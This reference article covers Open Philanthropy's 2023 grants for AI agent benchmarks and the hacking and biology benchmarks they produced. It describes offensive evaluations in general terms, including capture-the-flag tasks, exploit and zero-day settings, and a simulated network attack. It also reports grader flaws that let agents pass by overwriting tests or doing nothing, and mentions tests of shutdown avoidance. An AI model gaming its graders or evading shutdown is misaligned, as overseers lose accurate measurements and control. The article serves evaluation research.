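# Benchmarks funded by Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for LLM agent benchmarks

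## The 2023 call and the grants it produced

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. In November 2023 the American foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered money for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents do consequential real-world work. It closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. The money went to university laboratories, nonprofits and a few small companies, mostly for tests of hacking and of scientific research.

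An agent, in this sense, is a large language model (LLM) joined to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as opening a web page or running a command in a terminal. The program returns each result to the model and keeps a history of what has happened. A chatbot can draft a short script, but an agent can also run it, read the error message and try again. Engineers call the program a scaffold, and the same model can do much better or worse depending on how good its scaffold is.

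### What Open Philanthropy asked for

The call grew out of a disagreement about how capable AI agents would become. After GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, some experts predicted that agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, expected language models to run into basic limits well before that. Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants for research on AI risk, announced the call on 10 November in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) as a way to build scientific understanding of the question.

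Existing benchmarks did little to settle the disagreement between the two camps. Open Philanthropy pointed out that most of them asked chatbots self-contained questions and didn't require them to take actions. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, is typical. A few benchmarks tested agents in text adventures or video games, but it was unclear what skill at those games implied about the ability to do a job. The rest, such as WebShop and WebArena, had agents do small, realistic tasks on websites, but an agent could do them all perfectly and still be far from able to practice a profession. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, skeptical and worried experts had already given the same forecasts for scores on tests like MMLU, so rising scores could do little to bring their views closer together.

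Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks whose results would change people's minds about whether agents could soon automate large parts of important professions or cause a catastrophe. A high score should make a skeptic much more open to that idea, and a low score should reassure someone who feared it. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to meet three criteria, which it called the "three Cs".

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is how closely a measurement tracks the thing it is supposed to measure. For example, if a survey measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, some unhappy people will say they are satisfied because that is the respectable answer, and their scores will be too high. Open Philanthropy wanted to measure the effect that agents would have on the world in the near future, so it preferred tasks from real professions, in settings as realistic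 as possible. It held games to a higher bar because enthusiasts and skeptics would draw opposite conclusions from the same chess rating.

The second criterion was that at least the hardest tasks be consequential. As a rule of thumb, these should take a typical expert in a common and well-paid occupation a few hours or more. Open Philanthropy's extreme example was the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to go and make a million dollars. A more modest example was the AI company Anthropic's planned tests of whether a model could gather resources and avoid shutdown, which used tasks that would take a domain expert roughly two to eight hours.

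Third, scores should rise along a continuous scale. On several earlier benchmarks, models had jumped from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, which made those benchmarks poor at giving early warning. Open Philanthropy did not claim to know how to prevent such jumps, but it suggested partial credit, a graded series of easier tasks built from parts of the hard ones, and tasks with a natural quantity to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model that the agent has to train. It also suggested having experts rate how close an agent came to succeeding, or having a human help when the agent got stuck and counting the interventions.

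Meeting these criteria has drawbacks. A long, realistic task is expensive to run, its outcome depends partly on luck, and whether an agent did it well may be a matter of opinion. The slides for the applicants' webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, listed cheapness, low variance and objective grading as the properties to give up first (an RFP is a request for proposals). That ordering was sensible for a funder who wanted to change minds, but it left grantees with a hard engineering problem, because a benchmark won't change many minds if few people can afford to run it.

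To qualify, a project had to produce a suite of tasks in an environment the agent acts on, plus results for at least one agent. Open Philanthropy ruled out a good deal of neighboring work:

- designing better agents and checking them on existing benchmarks;
- testing a bare model that only returns text;
- testing whether agents refuse harmful requests, or what values they hold;
- building useful applications, such as tools for doctors;
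- broader studies of AI's effects, such as randomized trials of productivity.

The last of these belonged to a companion call, announced the same day, which Coefficient Giving closed in May 2024 after making only $2 million in grants. For the benchmarks, it expected to pay $0.3 million to $3 million over six months to two years, including the cost of running the models. Anyone could apply except ARC Evals, which later became METR. Its agent tests had served as a model for the call, but it was ineligible because Cotra was married to the head of its parent organization.

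### The grants

The table groups 23 grants by field: research; cybersecurity; office work, software and money-making; and forecasting. The details come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. A dash marks an award whose month is unknown.

| Recipient (lead) | Awarded | Amount | What the benchmark or study was to test | Grant page |
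|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | March 2024 | $2,946,250 | Biology research and development | Good Ventures |
| Center for Open Science (Brian Nosek, Tim Errington) | July 2024 | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | August 2024 | $1,052,500 | Accelerating AI research and development | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | — | $880,000 | Proposing machine learning research projects | Open Philanthropy |
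| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | — | $863,143 | AI research and development | Open Philanthropy |
| Friedrich Schiller University Jena (Kevin Jablonka) | October 2024 | $828,979 | Structural analysis in organic chemistry | Good Ventures |
| Boston University (Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster) | July 2024 | $756,396 | Academic machine learning research | Good Ventures |
| University of Oxford (Jakob Foerster) | September 2024 | $622,167 | Replicating computational science and engineering papers | Good Ventures |
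| Cambridge in America (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke) | July 2024 | $517,693 | Data science | Good Ventures |
| Matthew Kenney | — | $397,350 | Accelerating AI research and development | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | July 2024 | $2,937,000 | Cyberoffense | Good Ventures |
| New York University, with New Foundry (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | July 2024 | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
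| University of Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | — | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Good Ventures |
| University of Illinois Foundation (Daniel Kang) | — | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli (Paul Bricman) | — | $400,000 | Cyberoffense | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | May 2024 | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
| University of California, Berkeley (Koushik Sen) | — | $739,866 | Software engineering | Open Philanthropy |
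| Carnegie Mellon University (Graham Neubig) | March 2024 | $547,452 | Web-based work of engineers, managers and accountants | Good Ventures |
| University of Minnesota (Dongyeop Kang) | — | $74,132 | Legal tasks | Open Philanthropy |
| Harmony Intelligence | June 2024 | $54,270 | Making money autonomously | Good Ventures |
| FutureSearch | March 2024 | $606,600 | Forecasting geopolitical events | Good Ventures |
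| Metaculus | — | $532,400 | Forecasting tournaments between models and people | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute, with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory | — | $100,000 | Forecasting | Good Ventures |

Scientific and AI research received about $10.6 million and cybersecurity $7.9 million. Office work, software and money-making together received $2.5 million, and forecasting $1.2 million. More than four-fifths of the money therefore went to benchmarks for two of the three dangers named in the call, large-scale destruction and runaway research. Benchmarks for the third, the replacement of people in ordinary professions, received much less, although software engineering fits more than one of the three. The five largest grants make up just over half of the total.

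The 23 grants total $22.2 million, about $2.8 million less than the announced $25 million. Part of the gap comes from Harmony Intelligence, whose grant for the benchmark closest to Suleyman's million-dollar test was cut from $469,625 to $54,270. Good Ventures' *Harmony Intelligence — LLM Moneymaking Benchmark* dates the change to June 2025 and gives no reason. A cut of almost 90% suggests the project may have stopped early. The table also leaves out a second grant that Daniel Kang received in April 2025, after the call had closed. The $25 million was a round number, and it presumably included grants that had been promised but not yet awarded, since Open Philanthropy announced the closing on 26 July 2024 and the awards to Algorithmic Research Group, Oxford and Jena came later.

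Kenney's grant probably predates the public call. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* describes the 2024 award as a follow-up to support from September 2023, and Kenney's grant has the same purpose, described in nearly the same words. Cotra was already circulating a draft of the call in early September, so an early award under it is plausible. The evidence linking Hashimoto's grant to the call is Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, a copy of the database entry that includes the standard sentence about the call.

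### Tying a benchmark to a grant

A grant page describes what a group promised to do, but it is harder to find out what the group produced with the money. A university laboratory usually has several funders and several projects running at once, and it may have started on a benchmark before the award arrived.

An acknowledged output is a publication that credits the Open Philanthropy grant, either in its text or on its authors' pages. For example, in *From Open Science to AI*, the Center for Open Science thanks Open Philanthropy for supporting its benchmarks of whether AI systems can evaluate and replicate research. Wu (2024) independently confirms the grant in *Benchmark*, announcing the share that went to Old Dominion University, a partner, and naming the other universities involved.

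An inferred output is a publication by a funded group, on the funded subject, that is not known to credit the grant. If Stanford receives money for a cyberoffense benchmark and Stanford researchers release one, the two are probably connected. This is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement, and it is weaker still if the release comes only a few weeks after the award, since most of the work must have been done before then. A short interval does not rule out a connection, because the grant can still pay for later versions.

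### Whether the benchmarks would speed up AI

Open Philanthropy expected from the start the objection that good benchmarks could speed up AI development, and Cotra partly agreed. A good benchmark can reveal a commercial use and attract investment. It also lets developers test whether a change to a model's training or an agent's design raises the score. Anyone who thinks the world is unprepared for very powerful AI should count both effects as harms. Cotra did, and she told colleagues that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits were larger, because credible measurements could persuade people that little time was left, if that was true, and could support rules that tighten as AI abilities grow.

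Before launching the calls, Cotra checked whether others agreed with her plan. She was worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of the many people able to take a risky step takes it, even if nearly everyone else considers it a mistake. She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on existential risk from AI, and 30 answered. Eleven called the plan positive, fourteen leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less settled, with sixteen in favor and eleven torn. Cotra published the results on 14 November 2023 as *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*.

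Cotra chose the sample herself, and people who disliked the plan may not have bothered to fill in the form. But even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, the count would have been 25 in favor and 18 against. That is good enough for the survey's narrow purpose, which was to find out whether a majority of informed colleagues would have stopped her.

In a written answer, Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he had no idea whether the plan was good. He doubted that evaluations would measure the real problems and feared that they would create a false sense of security. Even a correct warning might be useless, he thought, because nobody had a workable plan for responding to it, and he would rather have seen effort go immediately into hard limits on capabilities. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive, depending on the scale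 of any training. He thought a $5 million run to train frontier models on game environments would be bad, but fine-tuning for under about $1 million was probably fine. Open Philanthropy could meet Habryka's condition by choosing its grants carefully, but it could not control what companies and governments would do with a bad result, which was Soares's concern.

The question had also told respondents to ignore opportunity cost, on which the plan was easier to criticize. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its firmest supporters, thought there was about a 50 percent chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Opportunity cost came up again after the grants were made. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside tally, counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy in 2024 and classed 68 percent of it as evaluations and benchmarking. Most of that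 came from this call. The tally objected that very little was left for work on making AI systems safe, as opposed to measuring what they can do. Its classification rests mostly on grant titles, so the exact share is rough, but the call clearly dominated the foundation's technical spending that year.

In July 2024 a critic noted that at least two of the grant recipients build agents professionally. Narasimhan at Princeton describes his goal as building intelligent agents. Neubig at Carnegie Mellon had co-founded All Hands AI, which develops an open-source agent that writes software. This raises the question of whether Open Philanthropy had funded the same progress it meant to measure.

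Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy had addressed this in the applicants' webinar the previous November. He explained that a benchmark needs a competent agent to show what current models can do, so some effort would go into building one, but he expected most of the work to go into measurement. According to the webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, grantees could also limit some risks by keeping a benchmark private.

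People who answered the critic in 2024 added that funding the useful part of someone's work can indirectly subsidize the rest. They considered this a fair worry about any grant but less of a problem with benchmarks, because the funder can examine the finished product and judge whether it got what it paid for. One of them doubted the value for money, suspecting that most such projects turn out underwhelming and finding the sums a little high, though normal for academic grants.

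The complaint about who received the money seems weak. People who have never built an agent would probably design a bad test of one, and a weak baseline agent would make the models look less capable than they are. The complaint that benchmarks give developers a target is stronger, and it applies no matter who builds them. How serious it is depends on whether developers would have found an equally good target anyway, and nobody in the exchange had evidence on that.

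### The February 2025 follow-up

In February 2025 the foundation opened a new call, in which it publicly assessed the 2023 call for the first time. It said that several of the benchmarks it had funded through the earlier call had already been used in pre-deployment testing (testing a model before its public release), although most of the grants were less than a year old. It named LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes had used both to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

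However, some of the relevant benchmarks were at or near saturation, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to tell them apart. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of five LAB-Bench categories. Cybench was not yet saturated, but it measured only a precursor of the real danger, because a model could do well on it without being able to discover the rare, previously unknown software flaws that elite attackers use. Coefficient Giving now wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, so that a strong score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Most existing tests could at best rule a risk out, when a model failed them.

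Open Philanthropy's new call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, narrowed the subject of benchmarks to global catastrophic risks, chiefly from AI that could automate AI research, carry out cyberattacks, undermine human oversight or quickly master unfamiliar adversarial settings. It also funded research on evaluation methods and ways to give outside testers access to models. The call offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant, with applications open until 1 April 2025. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had required the hardest tasks to take a typical professional a few hours, but fifteen months later it wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

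## Cybersecurity benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

Five grants from the 2023 call funded cybersecurity benchmarks. Laboratories at Stanford and the University of Illinois used two of these grants to produce three benchmarks and an audit of benchmarks made by others, and credited Open Philanthropy each time. In 2024, the best model in Stanford's main experiment with the earliest of these benchmarks solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks. By April 2026, a model had successfully attacked a small, weakly defended simulation of a company network that the British government uses for testing.

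### Cybench

Percy Liang's group at Stanford released Cybench in August 2024, only a month after Open Philanthropy awarded its grant, but *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) acknowledges the foundation's funding for the benchmark.

The benchmark consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Capture the flag is a contest format that security specialists use for training and sport. The organizers build a small computer system with a weakness and hide a secret string, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it. Teams submit the flag to prove they succeeded, which makes grading easy to automate because a program only has to compare two strings.

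The Stanford group took its tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. These set professional-level problems, whereas earlier public benchmarks of this kind had used contests for high-school or university students. The skills tested include cryptography, web security, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The group chose recent contests so that models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training. It also wrote a solution script for each task to prove it could be solved.

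Zhang and colleagues measured each problem's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest. These first-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They are more objective than the points organizers assign before anyone has tried a problem, but they are not perfectly comparable because team sizes differ between contests.

Many of the tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, and scores of zero reveal little about which models came closer to succeeding. The group therefore broke each task into subtasks, which are questions about the intermediate steps. One web-security task has five subtasks. The first is to identify the file that contains the account credentials, and the last is to find the flag. The agent receives the questions in order and has one chance to answer each. GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly, for a score of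 0.8.

In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to 15 steps per task. Without subtasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5 percent of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent. Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview, which the group added after the release, each solved 10 percent, and four other models solved between 5 and 7.5 percent. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22b and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved 7.5 percent of whole tasks, but with subtasks they earned 20.5, 15.2 and 11.7 percent in partial credit, respectively.

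### Testing models before release

The US government began using Cybench almost immediately. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They did the same for OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024, second joint report). Only the American institute ran Cybench. It fixed bugs in some of the tasks, allowed 100 steps instead of 15, and gave each model ten attempts at every task. It reported both the average success rate per attempt and the share of tasks that a model solved at least once. The second figure matters because a user who can check the result can keep trying.

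The table compares Stanford's figures with those from the American institute's December report. The two may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

| Model | Stanford, single attempt | US AISI, average per attempt | US AISI, solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 17.5% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
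| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | — | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1 | — | 34.5% | 45.0% |

o1-preview scored more than twice as high in the government's tests as in Stanford's. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of steps allowed, because the American institute found that a 15-step limit sharply lowered every model's success rate. Cybench scores therefore depend on a model's scaffold and budget, and are hard to compare across laboratories unless both match.

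The October Claude did no better on Cybench than the existing models, within measurement error. The evidence that o1 did better was stronger, since it solved every task that any of the other models solved, plus three more cryptography tasks. None of the five models solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes.

The British institute used 47 tasks of its own, 32 of them private, and unlike on Cybench, the October Claude scored higher than o1. On the easiest group, which the institute judged suitable for a technically competent person with no security training, o1 solved 79 percent within ten attempts and Claude 90 percent, a difference the institute considered within the margin of error. Still, the two sets of results together give less reason to think o1 was better at hacking than the Cybench scores alone do.

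Developers also adopted Cybench. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that by May 2025 Anthropic had included it in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the document that describes a model's tests at release. Anthropic tracked its models' Cybench scores for more than a year and reported a "striking improvement" with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. It also stressed the value of running each task many times, as a motivated attacker would. Under those conditions, even models several generations older did impressively.

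### BountyBench

The Stanford group said the key limitation of Cybench was that its contest puzzles are not real attacks. In May 2025 the group released BountyBench, which uses 25 real software projects and was also funded by Open Philanthropy. Companies and open-source foundations often pay outsiders a reward, or bug bounty, for reporting security flaws. The group collected 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485 and rebuilt the software as it was before each repair.

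Each flaw is the basis for three tasks. In "Detect", the agent must find a flaw without being told where to look. In "Exploit", it receives a report of a flaw and must show that the flaw can do damage. In "Patch", it must repair the flaw without breaking the rest of the program.

Detect is the hardest of these to grade because an agent might find any flaw. The grader accepts an attack that visibly disrupts the system. Otherwise, it runs the attack on the original software and on copies in which the group has repaired a known flaw. If the attack works on the original but fails on one of the copies, the agent must have found the flaw repaired in that copy. This method works only for flaws that the group has already catalogued, so an agent that discovers a new one may get no credit.

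The group tested eight agents with up to three attempts per task. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running on the model o3, did best at Detect but found only 12.5 percent of the flaws, worth $3,720. The group's own simple agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, led at Exploit with 67.5 percent. At Patch, Codex CLI reached 90 percent with either o3 or the smaller o4-mini.

Defenders' apparent advantage in these results depends heavily on the scaffold. With o3, Codex CLI repaired 90 percent of the flaws, while Stanford's scaffold repaired only 35 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that commercial coding agents patch well because they come with tools for reading and editing files, which help little in an attack. If so, an attacker with equally good tools for attacking might close much of the gap.

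Dollar values make the results easier to explain to people outside the field and fit Open Philanthropy's wish for consequential tasks, but they need careful reading. The group reports that agents completed $69,508 worth of repairs, but this total adds up the results of all eight agents, so it counts the same repair up to eight times. No agent earned more than $14,422 at Patch, less than half the value of the largest bounty. On these figures, none repaired the most valuable flaw, even though some repaired nine in ten flaws.

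To keep BountyBench useful as models improve, testers can give agents less information about each flaw. The levels range from no information, through the flaw's general category and the title of the bug report, to the full report. Knowing the category alone raised the combined value of the flaws that agents found from $9,700 to $18,705. Adding new software takes much longer than changing the information level, with up to tens of hours of manual work for each system or task.

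### CVE-Bench

Two months before BountyBench came out, Daniel Kang's group at Illinois released *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which is also based on real software. It uses 40 entries from the US government's database of known software flaws, which identifies each flaw by a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") number. All 40 flaws affect free web applications, such as online shops and content management systems, and have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The database published them between early May and mid-June 2024. The group took between 5 and 24 hours to rebuild each application and confirm that its flaw could be exploited. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences supported the research, and the American AI safety institute helped develop the benchmark.

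An agent succeeds if it causes any of eight kinds of harm, such as taking the website offline, altering its database or logging in as its administrator. In the "one-day" setting, the agent receives a short public description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting, it receives no description and has to find a flaw itself.

Zhu and colleagues ran three scaffolds on GPT-4o and gave them five attempts. The results section gives the best success rates as 13 percent for zero-day and 25 percent for one-day, but the introduction gives 13 percent for one-day. The lower one-day figure is probably right, because *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on self-improving hacking agents, lists the original results as at most 10 percent for zero-day and 12.5 percent for one-day.

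The scaffold that Stanford built for Cybench solved only 2.5 percent of the one-day tasks in CVE-Bench. Zhu and colleagues explain that it suits problems with a clear target, while a real application has to be explored first. This is some evidence that skill at contest puzzles transfers imperfectly to real software, although it comes from one scaffold and one model. AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, did better without descriptions of the flaws than with them. Without them, it sometimes found an easier flaw in the same application than the intended one. The difficulty of a CVE-Bench task therefore depends on the easiest flaw to exploit in the whole application, which the benchmark's designers may not know about.

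### The audit of agent benchmarks

In July 2025, Kang's group and two dozen collaborators published *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025), which examines whether such scores can be trusted. The paper distinguishes two kinds of flaw. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can complete a task without the skill being tested, or if the task is impossible. It lacks outcome validity if the grader passes incorrect work or fails correct work.

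They turned these ideas into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how their makers reported results. The table lists the faults whose effects the group measured.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Customer service | Gives credit for doing nothing when a request is impossible | An agent that returns empty answers scores 38% on the airline tasks |
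| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Lets agents overwrite the tests that grade them | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Tries too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld | Use of a desktop computer | Relies on live websites that have since changed | 28 points too low on browser tasks |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Accepts padded or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

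The most striking result is from τ-bench, where an agent that did nothing outscored one based on GPT-4o. The OSWorld result shows that faulty grading can also make models look weaker than they are, which is the worse mistake in a test of dangerous abilities.

Cybench passed all 12 validity checks that applied to it. Its failings were in reporting, where it had no safeguard against models having seen the tasks in training, no plan for updates, no measure of statistical significance and no comparison with a trivial agent. The validity result is a little generous, because the American institute had found bugs in some of the tasks the year before. Andy Zhang and Percy Liang co-wrote both Cybench and the audit.

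Kang's group found two flaws in the grader of its own benchmark, CVE-Bench. To detect one type of database attack, the grader searched the database's log for a particular command, but the command could appear there without having run. This inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. The grader also checked whether an agent had tricked the website into contacting a forbidden server, but agents could pass this check by contacting the server themselves. Fixing this flaw lowered success rates by another 10 percent.

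The 32.5-point error is larger than any score in the original CVE-Bench paper, so it must come from different runs, perhaps with stronger agents. The group corrected both faults in version 2.0 and replaced one of the eight success criteria in version 2.1.0. However, the highest published score comes from the uncorrected version 1.0. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reported 90 percent in February 2026, and OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks. Even if the faulty grader added the full 32.5 points, the score without them would be more than four times the best result from a year earlier.

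### The other three grants

Three grants totaling about $4.2 million, more than half of the cybersecurity money, went to New York University and New Foundry, the University of Maryland, and Straumli. Open Philanthropy funded the Maryland group's work for two years. Its pages on the three grants describe only the planned work.

The New York project is easy to confuse with the NYU CTF dataset, a collection of university-level contest problems that both Stanford papers cite. The dataset is not evidence of what the grant produced, because none of the grant's three leaders is among its authors and it already existed when Stanford released Cybench.

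### From puzzles to company networks

In February 2025, Coefficient Giving cautioned that Cybench measured only a precursor of catastrophic ability. It asked instead for tests of the entire "kill chain", the sequence of steps from choosing a target to doing the damage, with scores that testers could compare to the capabilities of particular kinds of attacker. A capture-the-flag task usually covers one or two of those steps.

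At that time models could not complete long sequences of steps. When the British institute tested the October 2024 Claude on planning and carrying out an attack, it solved about 70 percent of the easiest tasks but none of the eight that required the skills of at least a junior security professional.

The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now also uses simulated company networks, in which an agent must move through many connected machines. No model beat even the small, weakly defended one until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

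GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench two months before any model beat the institute's small network. This supports the foundation's caveat, because a high score on isolated flaws, even real and critical ones, did not mean that models could carry out a whole attack. But the gap was short, so it would have been right to treat the rising scores of 2025 as an early warning, with perhaps a year to prepare.

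Cybench probably has little left to measure in frontier models. In December 2024, o1 still failed more than half of its tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better only nine months later, and a newer model has since successfully attacked a simulated network.

A simulated network is closer to a test that could "rule in" a serious risk than a set of isolated flaws is, but the one that Claude Mythos Preview beat was small and weakly defended. A real company might notice the intruder and shut it out, and Cybench, BountyBench and CVE-Bench do not measure how well a model copes with such defenses.

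## Benchmarks of scientific and AI research, 2024 to 2026

The largest share of the money from the 2023 call paid for tests of whether AI agents can do research. Each funded group tested only some of the skills research requires, which include finding facts in papers, analyzing data, running other people's code and deciding what to study next. The best-documented progress was in running code. One Princeton benchmark has agents rerun the software behind published papers. On the hardest level, the best agent solved 21 percent of the tasks in September 2024, and another solved 95 percent in December 2025, after the Princeton group had corrected some grading errors.

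### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that aims to automate scientific research, received the largest grant of the call. Four months later, in July, Rodriques (2024) announced FutureHouse's first biology benchmark in *LAB-Bench* and thanked Open Philanthropy for supporting the work.

LAB-Bench consists of 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. Seven cover routine work: finding facts in the literature, databases and papers' supplementary files; reading figures and tables; handling DNA and protein sequences; and working with laboratory protocols. The eighth has 41 "cloning scenarios", multi-step problems about copying and assembling pieces of DNA, each of which would take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. FutureHouse kept a fifth of the questions private to check later whether models had trained on the public ones.

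FutureHouse also had people answer the questions, using any tools except AI chatbots. The models had no tools, and nearly all did much worse than the people. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which narrowly beat the people on tables, counting only the questions it chose to answer. The lack of tools explains some of the gap, but not the results on figures, where every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance.

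The human scores are less reliable for the cloning scenarios, which took so much effort that participants often skipped them. Rodriques warned that the resulting baseline might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. A model could therefore beat it without being as good as a competent biologist.

As released, LAB-Bench seems to be the kind of benchmark the call had excluded. Models only returned text, and even the hardest questions would take an expert much less than the few hours Open Philanthropy had suggested. The best argument for including it is that many questions in four of the categories require tools. For example, answering a question about a particular database entry normally requires opening the database. The questions become small agent tasks if a tester supplies those tools, as the US AI Safety Institute did within months.

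The institute first tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model did much worse than human experts on most of the biology questions, but sometimes beat them when it could use bioinformatics software.

The institute tested OpenAI's o1 on 1,166 questions from five categories. US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 matched the experts at reading tables but not in the other four categories. With access to Python and some biology packages, it came close to the experts on DNA and protein sequences. It also reached the human level on the cloning scenarios when the institute ran each question 20 times and took the most common answer, although the low baseline makes this less impressive.

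The institute then rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply the answer themselves. Scores generally fell, which suggests that seeing the options had helped the models. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a piece of DNA. In a multiple-choice test, a model that makes this error can often pick the nearest option and get full credit.

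AI companies use parts of LAB-Bench to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists four LAB-Bench categories among those tests. Anthropic still included a subset of the benchmark in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, seven months after Open Philanthropy warned that it was nearing saturation.

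### BixBench and LABBench2

FutureHouse's next benchmark, BixBench, fits the call much better. FutureHouse and its partner ScienceMachine released it in March 2025 to test agents on bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) names no funder, so it is an inference that BixBench came from the grant.

Bioinformaticians supplied 53 real analyses, each with a hypothesis, the data, the code and a conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions about them, and human analysts approved, edited or rejected each one, leaving 296 questions. The agent receives the data in an environment with the necessary software installed, runs its own analysis and writes an answer.

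Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 9 percent. When FutureHouse offered multiple-choice options and required the models to pick one, both did slightly better than chance. They did about as well from memory, without analyzing any data, so their analyses had contributed almost nothing. Taking the majority answer from ten runs did not help. Telling the agents not to draw charts helped somewhat, apparently because they had trouble reading the charts they drew.

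Rodriques and colleagues wrote that saturating BixBench would mark a major breakthrough. In 2026 *LifeSciBench*, a paper by Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, described BixBench as mostly saturated, without giving scores. Agents had clearly become much better at this kind of analysis, but the benchmark was probably also easier than real research, because its questions have known answers and someone else has already chosen the data and set up the software.

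LAB-Bench also needed a replacement because models had nearly saturated several of its categories and had passed the human baseline on its cloning scenarios, according to *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026). The new benchmark has about 1,900 tasks, requires models to write their own answers, and adds searches of patents and clinical trials.

Many of the new tasks in LABBench2 include steps that LAB-Bench's questions left out. LAB-Bench gave the model a figure and a question about it. LABBench2 provides the figure in one version of this task and the whole paper in another, while in the hardest version the model has to find the paper itself. In the new cloning tasks, the model has to design a complete protocol, which a program checks by simulating the procedure.

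Scores were 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Models read figures and tables well when given them directly, but did worse when they had to find them first. Specialized databases remained difficult even with web search. Laurent and colleagues changed the questions, the answer format and the materials together, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the drop.

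LABBench2 has a weaker link to the 2024 grant than LAB-Bench does. Its acknowledgements do not mention Open Philanthropy, and most of its contributors work at the company Edison Scientific, though several have ties to FutureHouse.

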